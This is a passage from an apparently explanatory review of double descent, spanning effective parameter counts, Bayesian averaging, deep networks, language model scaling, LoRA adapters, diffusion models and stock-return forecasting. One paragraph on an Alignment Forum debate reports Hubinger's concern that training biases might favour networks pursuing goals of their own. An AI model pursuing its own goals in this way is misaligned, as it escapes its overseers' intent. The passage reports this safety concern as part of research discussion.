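If the weights don't depend on the labels, label noise of variance σ² gives the prediction at x a variance of σ²‖s(x)‖². The effective number of parameters at new inputs is therefore the average of this variance over those inputs, multiplied by n/σ². Apart from a scale factor, it equals the expressed information of a minimum-norm fit. The new horizontal axis is therefore proportional to one part of the test error, the variance caused by label noise.

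Hastie and colleagues' formulas show how this changes a curve. For independent features with equal variance, the effective number of parameters at new inputs is about nγ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and n/(γ − 1) above it. The table applies these expressions to the earlier example in which the omitted share of the signal falls as (1 + γ)^(−1.5), with 100 data points, an SNR of 5 and σ² = 1.

| Features | Effective number at new inputs | Excess risk |
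|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 4.93 |
| 50 | 100 | 6.44 |
| 90 | 900 | 28.1 |
| 110 | 1,000 | 28.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 4.94 |
| 350 | 40 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 4.64 |

For models past the threshold, excess risk follows a U-shaped curve as the effective number of parameters rises. It falls from 4.64 at an effective number of 11 to 4.33 at 40, then climbs to 4.94 at 100 and 28.4 at 1,000. The smaller models lie on a separate, higher curve. The models with 50 and 200 features both have an effective number of 100, but their excess risks are 6.44 and 4.94 respectively, because the larger model leaves out less of the signal.

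In Curth and colleagues' experiments, adding raw features or trees lowered the whole U-shaped error curve and moved it to the left. It also flattened the rising side, so exact fitting did less harm. Their argument therefore doesn't contradict the claim that large models can generalise better than small ones. A U-shape in k, the number of directions the model keeps, suggests that the best fit usually has k below n, the number of data points, and so doesn't interpolate.

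The effective number of parameters can't be computed without the inputs and, for trees, a fitted model, because the leaves depend on the labels. It also isn't really a count, since it reaches 900 for a model with 90 features. Curth and colleagues suggest using it to choose between models that fit the training data exactly, without needing held-out labels. When they tested boosted trees of various sizes and learning rates, exact fits with lower effective numbers tended to have lower test error, though Curth and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. Like the rule based on expressed information, this one can fail badly when models differ in bias.

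*A U-turn on Double Descent* disagrees with the 2019 paper less than its title suggests. In the 2019 paper, Belkin and colleagues also held that the parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, and they explained the second descent by the falling norm of the coefficients. They cited a 1998 paper in which Peter Bartlett argued that the size of a network's weights matters more than their number. Both groups also agree that adding features past the threshold improves the minimum-norm fit. Belkin's group concluded that the U-shaped curve was incomplete, while Curth's group keeps the U by changing what the horizontal axis measures. The remaining dispute is mostly over what to call complexity, except for trees and boosting, where Curth's group is right about the experiment.

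Curth and colleagues left out neural networks, whose predictions aren't directly given as weighted sums of the training labels. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) closely approximates a trained network's predictions in that form. With squared error, each small training step changes the predictions by roughly a weighted sum of the current training errors, so adding up the steps gives a weight for every label. On a network trained to tell 3s from 5s, the approximation error was negligible when the steps were small.

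They applied the method to networks with one hidden layer, trained to tell cats from dogs. As the networks grew, double descent coincided with a gap opening between the effective number of parameters at training inputs and the number at test inputs. This extends the argument to small networks, but the calculation requires a gradient for every training and test example at every training step, so it is probably impractical for very large ones.

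### Effective dimension

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, count the directions in parameter space that the data determine. They use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. (These λ's are not the ridge penalty.) The effective dimension is

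λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …,

where z is a positive constant. A sharply curved direction adds almost 1 to the sum and a flat one almost 0. In Bayesian linear regression with more parameters than data points, they prove that at least p − n directions remain exactly as uncertain after the data arrive as before, so the data can determine at most n parameters.

Maddox and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network, ResNet-18, at many widths on CIFAR-100. Once the training loss was close to zero, wider networks had a lower effective dimension, calculated from the training data alone, and a lower test loss. They also compared convolutional networks of different widths and depths. Among those with low training loss, the wide, shallow ones had a high effective dimension and predicted badly.

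Effective dimensionality, which is computed from the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss, depends on how a network is parameterised. If a hidden unit computes max(v·x, 0), multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the Hessian but leaves every prediction the same. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same parameterisation.

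Curth and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that effective dimension can't explain double descent in minimum-norm regression. As z goes to zero, the sum approaches the number of nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX, which is n at every size past the threshold. Keeping z fixed doesn't help, because adding a feature can't lower these eigenvalues, so it can't lower the effective dimension either. In the earlier example with one data point and p features all equal to 1, the only nonzero eigenvalue is p. With z = 1, the effective dimension rises from 0.5 with one feature to 0.99 with a hundred. Over the same increase in features, the effective number of parameters at new inputs whose features are independent with variance 1 falls from 1 to 0.01.

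*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that the effective dimension of a linear model falls past the interpolation threshold. Given the formula, this result must depend on some further choice, such as rescaling the features or z as the model grows.

### Flexible models that prefer simple functions

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who wrote that paper and co-wrote the one on effective dimension, argues that double descent isn't mysterious if we don't equate complexity with model size. The usual way to prevent overfitting is to exclude functions, for example by allowing only polynomials of degree 2. Wilson instead recommends a soft inductive bias, which allows every function but favours some over others. His main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that the fit uses high powers only when the data require them.

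He compared a polynomial of degree 15, penalised in this way, with unpenalised polynomials of degree 2 and 15 on three problems of differing difficulty. Over 100 repetitions at each sample size, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others. A similar polynomial of degree 150 fits simple data with a simple curve and can also fit pure noise exactly. The rescaled Chebyshev basis of Wein and Wojtowytsch works on the same principle, and it produced double descent where the unscaled basis gave only spikes. The number of coefficients is therefore a poor guide to complexity unless one also knows which of them the fitting rule tends to use.

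Wilson also claims that decades-old theory already covers exact fitting. One of his examples is a bound that holds for any model that can be stored in C bits, given its architecture. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points between training and test error requires compressing the trained network to about 1,400 bits, or less than 200 bytes. Although this is a severe requirement, Wilson cites a related bound by Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

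This is good evidence that networks with many parameters can be simple. It does less to explain benign overfitting, because the difficulty that Sterkenburg and colleagues described for classical guarantees also applies here. If one label in ten is wrong, the bound can hold for an exact fit only if C is at least about 0.03 bits per training example, so C must grow with the dataset.

### The Bayesian reading

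A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over the parameters, called a prior, and updates it with the data. This approach inherently favours small models. A common approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, scores a model by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data and subtracting (p/2) ln n, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. With 20 data points, each extra parameter lowers this score by about 1.5, unless the fit improves.

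Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, argue that this preference is compatible with a second descent. The approximation is poor when p > n, and the risk of a large model then depends heavily on its prior, which acts as a penalty on the coefficients. They illustrate double descent by fitting Legendre polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from sin(5x). Test error was low at degree 5, peaked near degree 20 and fell again beyond degree 30. They conclude that an analyst can over-parameterise instead of searching for the best degree. But the improvement they describe is relative to the fit at the threshold, near degree 20, and they call degree 5 the classical optimum.

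The earlier ridge results give the Bayesian reading firmer support. If the features are independent with equal variance, and the prior gives each true coefficient mean zero and variance r²/p, the Bayesian prediction is ridge regression with nλ = pσ²/r², exactly the penalty that removed the peak. The same prior leads to the minimum-norm fit if the labels are assumed to contain no noise, so on this reading the peak comes from treating noisy labels as exact.

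To test the idea on neural networks, Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, after replacing a fifth of the labels with random ones. For each width, they compared ordinary training with an approximate Bayesian prediction. They computed this prediction by adding noise to gradient descent under a Gaussian prior and averaging the predicted probabilities over eight runs with ten saved networks each. Test loss had a clear peak for the ordinary networks but no pronounced one for the approximate Bayesian prediction.

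They repeated the experiment with entirely random labels, where the best any predictor can do is give each of the ten categories a probability of 1/10, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303. At a width near the peak, the approximate Bayesian prediction had a loss of 2.303, while the ordinary networks averaged 8.659. A loss of 8.659 means giving the actual label a probability of about 0.0002 on a typical image, so the ordinary networks were extremely confident about labels that were impossible to predict.

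Part of the improvement comes from averaging alone. Cheng and Spiegel found that averaging 32 ordinary networks trained on the partly random labels was enough to make the classification error fall steadily with width. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but didn't remove it. Doubling the length of the Bayesian runs changed their loss by less than 0.02, but Cheng and Spiegel don't claim that the runs had converged to the exact Bayesian answer.

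## Does double descent occur in deep neural networks and language models?

In *Deep Double Descent* (December 2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues at Harvard and OpenAI looked for double descent in the kinds of neural network that engineers were using at the time. They found a peak in test error for both image classifiers and translation models. The peak was strongest when they had deliberately made some of the training labels wrong.

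### Peaks in model size and dataset size

Their best-known experiment trained versions of the 18-layer image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They gave 15% of the photographs a wrong label and varied the network's width up to that of the standard ResNet-18. Each network went through the data 4,000 times, with no penalty on the weights. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the point where networks could first fit nearly all the training labels, and then fell again. Belkin's group had changed its training recipe at the threshold in its own network experiment. The ResNet-18 experiment used the same recipe at every width, so a change of recipe can't explain the peak.

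Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with an average training error below a small threshold, which they set at 10%. This measure depends on the data and the length of training as well as on the network. They conjectured that any change that increases effective model complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, but may raise or lower test error when the two are close.

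The experiments fit this conjecture well. Adding more wrong labels, adding training images, or training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images all make the data harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. But the conjecture doesn't specify how close to n is too close, and the 10% cut-off is a rule of thumb. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, also point out that linear models behave differently, because far past the threshold their test error can reach a minimum and then rise again as features are added.

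The number of parameters alone doesn't predict where the peak falls in these networks. The group also used a five-layer convolutional network, which has 1,558,026 parameters at width 64 and grows roughly with the square of the width. When Cheng and Spiegel trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels, test loss peaked near width 14, or about 76,000 parameters. The rule that worked for Belkin's small network, the number of images times the number of categories, would put the threshold at 500,000. One likely reason for the gap is that a classifier only has to give the right category the highest score, which is much easier than satisfying ten equations per image.

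Extra data can also hurt. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to translate German into English. For some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentences gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. More data lowers the curve of test loss against model size, but it also moves the peak toward larger models. A model that easily fits 4,000 sentences may only just fit 18,000, which puts it near the peak. For convolutional networks, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of model sizes, so training on four times as many images brought no improvement.

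### Wrong labels and long training

With the original CIFAR-10 labels, ResNet-18's test error plateaued near the interpolation threshold but did not peak. A peak did appear without added label noise on CIFAR-100 and in translation, though those data may not be clean. Stephenson and Lee avoided CIFAR-100 because many of its labels are wrong or ambiguous.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, also found that the peak grew with the share of wrong labels, both in networks with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 MNIST digits and in convolutional networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With MNIST's original labels the peak was very small, and they suggest that the few mislabelled digits in the dataset may explain it.

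Nakkiran and colleagues argue that adding wrong labels is a convenient way to make a task harder than the network can represent, and that the randomness of the errors does not itself cause the peak. If a fixed but very complicated rule decided which labels were wrong, a perfect predictor could get every label right, but a network unable to learn the rule would behave exactly as it does with random errors. This agrees with the linear theory, in which the signal from omitted features acts as extra noise and produces a peak even when every label is correct.

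The peaks also depend on training for a very long time. Most of them disappeared when the experimenters stopped training each network at its lowest test error. The one exception they found was ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. With this early stopping, they never saw extra data raise test error, although they knew of no reason why it couldn't.

### Peaks during training

Test error can also peak while a large network trains. Nakkiran and colleagues found that with 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, test error for a wide ResNet-18 fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again with further training. This pattern is called epoch-wise double descent, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data had a U-shaped test error curve and did best if stopped early, while test error for the smallest networks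 kept falling. None of the experiments without added label noise showed a rise and second fall during training.

One explanation is that networks learn some features much faster than others. Suppose that a linear model has one fast feature and another that it learns a thousand times more slowly. At the start, the fast feature contributes 1 to the test error and the slow one 0.4. Learning the fast feature completely replaces its contribution with an error v caused by label noise, while learning the slow one removes its contribution entirely. Gradient descent then gives these test errors, leaving out the part that no predictor could avoid:

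| Noise error v | First minimum | Later peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no visible rise | no visible rise | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 2.39 | 2.00 |

The error first reaches a minimum partway through learning the fast feature, when the model has learned most of the signal and little of the noise. Learning the rest of the noise raises the error, and learning the slow feature lowers it again. With little noise the rise is too small to see, and with a lot of noise the second fall doesn't bring the error back down to its first minimum.

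Stephenson and Lee built a fuller model on this idea and compared it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using ten runs for each setting and up to 10% wrong labels. The rise and second fall appeared only in the wider networks, once roughly 2.5% of the labels were wrong. At higher noise levels the second minimum was no lower than the first, so stopping early was best. Double descent therefore matters in practice only for a limited range of noise levels, where stopping at the first rise would miss a better network.

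They also removed the effect in two ways. Taking slowly learned features out of the images made the final network worse, while changing the training dynamics matched or improved on standard training. The second result counts against the conjecture that a peak must appear whenever effective complexity passes n, because these networks also went from underfitting to fitting as they trained.

### When a wide network behaves like linear regression

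The link from the linear theory to neural networks is an approximation that works when training barely moves the weights. Let f(x; w) be the network's output for input x with weights w, and let w₀ be the random starting weights. For small changes,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀),

where g(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight at the start. The entries of g(x) depend on the input but stay fixed during training, so they play the role of features. The changes w − w₀ are the coefficients, and they begin at zero, so gradient descent treats the network as minimum-norm regression with one feature per weight.

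A network with m hidden units shows why width helps. Suppose its output is the sum of ±max(v·x, 0) over the units, divided by √m, and training changes only each unit's vector v. For an input of length 1, about half the units are active. The smallest change that raises the output by 1 moves each active unit's v by 2/√m, which is 0.2 with 100 units and 0.002 with a million. In a wide network, many tiny movements add up to a large change in the output, while each unit responds to new inputs almost as it did at the start.

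The scaling matters as much as the width. If the sum is divided by m instead of √m, each active unit has to move by 2 however many there are. Its response to other inputs then changes substantially, so the network learns its features from the data and the linear formulas no longer apply. Most practical networks learn features to some degree. For example, an image network may begin with random filters and end with ones that respond to edges and textures, and a theory with fixed features can't describe how these filters develop.

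Umar and colleagues measured how far hidden layers had moved during training by comparing which images were most similar in each layer's representation. In very large networks trained on correct labels, the hidden layer agreed closely with a layer of random features. Networks trained on random labels ended with hidden layers that were less informative than random features and gave worse predictions, so their weights had moved a long way to encode the labels. Whether the approximation holds for a given architecture can therefore depend on the labels.

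When only some labels were wrong, very large networks learned nearly the same hidden layer as with correct labels, and the noise mostly affected the final layer. This resembles what happens in linear models, which absorb noise through the coefficients on a stable set of features, but it is only a resemblance. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the research team's own summary of the 2019 results, says that training leads large networks to good fits "for reasons we don't yet understand".

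### Why scaling studies of language models show no peak

Studies generally find that test loss falls smoothly as language models get larger. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, cite this as evidence that double descent rarely matters in practice, and note the same pattern in large image models. They suggest that regularisation removes the peak in test loss, whether through an explicit penalty, early stopping or the training algorithm itself. They also argue that parameter count may be a poor measure of model complexity. They consider double descent an edge case that is useful for testing general theories of deep learning but is not a problem engineers need to solve.

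The reason is simpler for language models, which have far more training data than parameters. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each token of text is a training example. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter. Companies rarely publish both numbers for their newest commercial models. By comparison, the convolutional network that peaked on random labels had about 0.7 images per parameter. The comparison is rough because text is partly predictable and random labels aren't, but with a gap of more than fiftyfold, such a language model is unlikely to come close to fitting all of its text exactly. The translation models that peaked trained on at most 200,000 sentences.

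Larger language models therefore beat smaller ones for reasons that don't involve interpolation. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, begin with the formula that earlier scaling studies fitted to test loss:

loss = L₀ + A/p^0.46 + B/n^0.51,

where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid. Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 27%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 30%. A small model with unlimited data still has the second term, so a sufficiently large model with limited data will beat it.

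Their explanation is that a small model uses its capacity on common tasks. In their simplified model, a network of width N learns the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much variance the feature explains. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each explain variance in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's top five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network of width four therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, while a network of width five learns that task's best feature.

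Huang and colleagues also trained five language models, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. Even the largest had about 50 tokens per parameter. They mixed two artificial tasks into the text at controlled frequencies. One was comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, and they kept half for testing. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they also answered unseen questions correctly, so they had learned the rule instead of memorising examples.

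Smaller models seemed to forget rare tasks between examples. Spacing the same number of examples further apart made learning worse. The researchers also measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that improves the rare task. The alignment was close to zero in the billion-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the task.

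The largest model in this experiment is much smaller than commercial ones, and the tasks were artificial. But the experiment gives a concrete reason for larger models to perform better while they are underparameterised. In classical terms, they have less bias, and there is so much data that variance doesn't cancel the gain.

### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, often uses only a few thousand examples, so the model can easily fit them exactly. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices. The engineer chooses their shared inner dimension r, called the rank, and a larger r means more trainable weights.

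Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, tested whether raising the adapter rank r past the peak helps. Most of the experiments used image transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Ma fine-tuned them on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, 20% of them mislabelled, by adapting certain matrices in the last six blocks, and compared this with fully training the same matrices. In the two models below, an adapter of rank 144 has as many trainable weights as full training, and rank 192 is the lowest that can express every possible change to the matrices. The table gives test loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct label a higher probability.

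| Adapter rank | Trainable weights relative to full training | DeiT-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 1.571 | 1.537 |
| Peak (64 for DeiT-Tiny, 96 for ViT-Tiny) | 0.44 and 0.67 | 2.102 | 1.902 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 2.089 | 1.885 |
| 192 | 1.33 | 2.069 | 1.871 |
| 384 | 2.67 | 2.019 | 1.848 |
| 576 | 4.00 | 1.983 | 1.844 |
| 768 | 5.33 | 1.953 | 1.836 |
| Full training | 1 | 1.979 | 1.802 |

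The second descent does occur, but it is slow. DeiT-Tiny first matches full training at rank 576, with four times as many trainable weights, and ViT-Tiny doesn't match it at any rank tested. The DeiT-Tiny match depends on using the same learning rate for the adapter and full training. With the best learning rate for each, the adapter is slightly worse at rank 576, though within the margin Ma had set for calling them equal. In both models, rank 1 has by far the lowest loss of any rank tested.

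Ma repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using 5,000 news articles, 20% of them wrongly labelled. At adapter rank 448 the loss had already fallen below its minimum before the peak. This is a complete double descent by the usual standard, which compares a curve only with its own first minimum. But full training was better than the adapter at every rank up to 3,584, so that standard alone would have made a large adapter look better than it was.

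The peak shrank from 0.53 to 0.16 when Ma chose the learning rate, penalty and stopping time using correctly labelled validation images. Every run Ma chose this way had stopped before fitting the training labels exactly.

In another experiment, Ma found that the second descent depends on how a model represents its changes as well as on which changes it can make. At rank 192 and above, the adapter and full training can reach the same set of functions. When Ma gave one of the adapter's two thin matrices perpendicular rows of equal length and froze it, the gap between the adapter and full training nearly vanished. Similarly, in the earlier polynomial results, rewriting the same functions in a different basis changed which exact fit had the smallest norm.

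### Diffusion models and the wrong target

Exact fitting is a more serious problem for diffusion models, which generate images. They are trained to predict the random noise added to images. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step. The training objective is a squared error, so one might expect a second descent. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) found one in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, but it ends on a harmful plateau.

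Researchers trained networks with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on small grey photographs of faces, pairing each photograph with a fixed number of noise patterns. Test loss fell, rose to a peak where the training loss first came close to zero, and then fell again to a plateau above its first minimum. This plateau was highest when the images had little added noise. A random-features model, for which the researchers derived the curves exactly, behaved the same way.

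The training objective causes the plateau. Suppose each image is a single pixel with brightness anywhere from 0 to 1, and the two training images have values 0 and 1. The model is given a new image whose value is 0.4 after noise of standard deviation 0.1 has been added. The right answer is about 0.4, but a model trained only on noisy copies of 0 and 1 gets its lowest training loss by returning the nearer training image, 0. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the right answer is 0.49 and the model's is 0.48, so the error is small.

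A large enough model with many noise patterns per image therefore learns to reproduce its training images. The preference for small-norm fits still works, but it leads towards the best solution of the training problem, which is to memorise the dataset. In the random-features model, the bias starts to grow when the number of features passes the number of images, n, but the peak comes only when it reaches nm, where m is the number of noise patterns per image. With m = 1, as in ordinary regression, the second descent goes below the first, but the harm is already visible with m = 2.

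In practice m, the number of noisy copies of each training image, is around 2,000, because engineers draw fresh noise at each pass through the data. For the face networks, the peak came at roughly n × m × 1,024 parameters, one for each pixel of each noisy image. With 2,048 photographs, a tiny dataset, that is about 17 million parameters at m = 8 and about 4 billion at m = 2,000. Urfin and colleagues conclude that practical diffusion models are on the rising part of the curve before the peak, where memorisation has already begun.

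Larger models still do better if something prevents them from fitting the training data exactly. With the best ridge penalty at each size, test loss in the random-features model fell steadily as features were added. When training was stopped at the best time, test loss for the face networks also fell steadily with size, although a separate measure of image quality still had a peak. The experiments covered one dataset and networks much smaller than the largest commercial ones, but they show that larger models can be better even when fitting the training data exactly is a mistake.

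### Do larger networks prefer simpler functions?

Soon after the 2019 results appeared, researchers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety, debated their implications for future models. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) argued that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. At the threshold, a model has very few ways to fit the data exactly. Past it there are many, so the biases of the training method have more influence on the result. If those biases favour simple functions, larger models that fit the data perfectly will tend to be simpler. Hubinger was arguing against the idea that the data eventually outweigh these biases as models grow. Hubinger's concern was that a bias towards simple, compressed solutions might favour networks that pursue goals of their own.

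A commenter called samsamoa replied that the effect appears only after excessively long training, and that with early stopping larger models steadily improve. Hubinger agreed about early stopping but maintained that larger models also have better preferences. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, doubted that double descent happens in most realistic settings and expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterised. The token counts above support Shah's last point, at least for the initial training of language models.

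John Maxwell objected to the word "simple", which can mean smooth or easy to describe briefly. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, and a penalty on the weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description. The objection is strong because the theory of minimum-norm fits concerns the size of coefficients and, for suitable features, smoothness, and doesn't establish that larger networks learn functions with shorter descriptions. When Matthew Barnett asked whether a person's idea of a dog should then be simpler than an image classifier's, Hubinger narrowed the claim to models that fit the same dataset perfectly.

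Another commenter, FactorialCode, asked whether the peak would remain if one averaged over all plausible networks, as a Bayesian would, instead of using the single network that training produces. Cheng and Spiegel's 2026 experiments suggest it mostly wouldn't, since their approximate Bayesian average had no pronounced peak. Their argument starts from data compression. A predictor that gives the correct label a probability q can encode that label in log₂(1/q) bits, so a high test loss means an inefficient code.

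They proved an upper limit on a trained network's excess loss, made up of four costs:

- the mismatch between the truth and anything the network family can represent
- the price that any predictor pays for not knowing the right parameters in advance
- the cost of choosing a particular prior
- the extra loss from using one fitted network instead of the Bayesian average

The extra loss from not knowing the parameters can only rise as the family of networks grows, so it can't explain why test loss falls after the peak. When the labels are entirely random, there is no mismatch between the family and the true label probabilities, because a network whose final weights are all zero gives each of the ten categories the correct probability of 1/10. The ordinary networks still had a peak in test loss with these labels, but the Bayesian average did not.

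This is good evidence, but not proof, that much of the peak comes from relying on a single fitted network. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and Cheng and Spiegel didn't measure the last quantity directly. The widest networks for which they computed the Bayesian average had about six million parameters.

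## Do models with more parameters than data win in forecasting and economics?

Economic forecasters rarely have as much data as developers of language models. Ninety years of monthly stock returns contain about 1,100 observations, and most of their variation is noise. The best-known dispute over large models in economics is about using such data to forecast next month's return on the US stock market.

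### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; published in the Journal of Finance in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued that forecasters should use the largest model they can compute. They started with 15 predictors: the market's return in the previous month and 14 standard series compiled by the economists Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch, including dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random waves and fitted them by ridge regression to the latest 12 months of returns, so the largest model had 1,000 parameters for each data point (γ = 1,000). They then forecast the following month, moved the window forward and repeated this up to 2020.

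The forecasts drive a trading strategy that holds more stock when the forecast is higher. The strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return. Its information ratio is the same calculation for the part of the return that a constant holding of the market doesn't explain. When the penalty λ was small, the Sharpe ratio dipped near 12 features and then rose as Kelly and colleagues added more. With 12,000 features and λ = 1,000, the annual Sharpe ratio was 0.47 and the information ratio was 0.31, with a t-statistic of 2.9 (values above about 2 are conventionally significant).

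The strategy's Sharpe ratio is less impressive beside that of holding the market, which *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts at 0.51 over the same decades. The strategy is therefore useful mainly in combination with a market holding. An information ratio of 0.31 would raise the best achievable Sharpe ratio for the combination from 0.51 to about 0.60.

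Kelly and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the 15 original predictors. With 15 parameters and 12 data points, it is close to the interpolation threshold, and without a penalty its squared error was about 99 times that of predicting zero. With a penalty of λ = 1,000, its Sharpe ratio was 0.46, almost the same as that of the model with 12,000 features. The larger model's strategy had an information ratio of 0.26 relative to the smaller one's, so the two aren't identical, but most of the improvement over the unpenalised regression came from the penalty.

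### What the theory promises

Kelly and colleagues' theory explains how a strategy can make money with forecasts that have a large squared error. If every forecast is ten times too big, the error is very large, but the strategy's Sharpe ratio doesn't change because it holds ten times as much stock every month.

Suppose that the true relationship involves D features of equal variance, each equally useful on average, and that the model contains p of them. Once p exceeds the number of data points n, the shrinkage of the minimum-norm fit exactly offsets the signal from added features, so the fit always captures a share n/D of the signal. The strategy's expected profit therefore stays flat as features are added, but its volatility falls, so its Sharpe ratio rises. Kelly and colleagues prove that with the best penalty λ at each size, forecast accuracy and the Sharpe ratio both rise with every added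 feature. Like the second theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues, this result requires late features to be as useful as early ones, which is reasonable for random waves. Because it assumes a tuned penalty, it supports using large models but not fitting the data exactly.

Kelly and colleagues' theory also doesn't establish how large the gains are. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, calculated them for the same kind of model. With 12 data points, 12,000 equally variable features and the noise level that Kelly and colleagues had assumed, the unpenalised strategy would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.017. Even with no noise, it would reach only about 0.10, so the theory can't explain the 0.3 in their data. Nagel's calculation doesn't rule out learning in general, because a minimum-norm fit can do much better when the signal lies in a few high-variance directions.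 Nagel also found a simpler explanation for the results.

### A timing rule in disguise

A minimum-norm forecast weights the training labels, here the last 12 monthly returns, by how similar the current month's predictors are to those of each earlier month. With thousands of the waves that Kelly and colleagues used, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their 15 predictors. The similarity is 0.15 if every predictor differs by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 0.0006 if every predictor differs by half a standard deviation.

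Most of the predictors move slowly, so the month most like the present one is usually the one just before it. The forecast therefore puts the most weight on the latest returns, which makes this a momentum strategy that buys after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, even neighbouring months look different and all the weights shrink, so the strategy holds less stock. Kelly and colleagues had reported that the strategy cut its holdings before 14 of 15 recessions and interpreted this as learned behaviour. Nagel attributes it to the shrinking weights, since predictors tend to be more volatile in recessions.

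Nagel expressed this as a rule with no fitting. It weights the last 12 returns in the proportions 12, 11, 10, down to 1, and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. Nagel compared the rule with the nearly unpenalised 12,000-feature strategy on the real data and on two altered versions. The first added artificial noise to the returns so that rises tended to reverse. The second randomly flipped the sign of each predictor's monthly surprises, which destroyed most of the predictors' information but kept their slow movement and changing volatility.

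| Data | Information ratio, 12,000 features | Information ratio, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Predictors scrambled | 0.228 | 0.388 |

The result with scrambled predictors is the most damaging for Kelly and colleagues. A model that had learned how dividend yields or interest rates predict returns should do much worse when those predictors move randomly, but this one lost only about a tenth of its information ratio. The reversal test is cruder because the added noise was about twice as large as the market's normal monthly movements. When Nagel controlled for the simple rule as well as the market, the strategy's unexplained return fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 0.9.

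The weights in any ridge regression depend only on the inputs, so it is not a fault that they don't depend on the returns. With decades of data, the same method would sensibly average the returns that followed past months resembling the present, but with 12 months of data it can only draw on the recent past.

Kelly and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that a standard momentum strategy didn't explain their results and that the most useful predictors were the fastest-moving ones, including the previous month's market return. But the momentum strategy they tested scales its holdings by the volatility of returns, whereas Nagel's rule uses the volatility of the predictors.

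### Shrinking towards the historical average

Guo and colleagues proposed an even simpler benchmark, the plain average of the last 12 returns. They repeated the experiment with an intercept, a constant that the penalty doesn't shrink. The forecast then equals that average plus a correction from the slopes, the coefficients on the waves.

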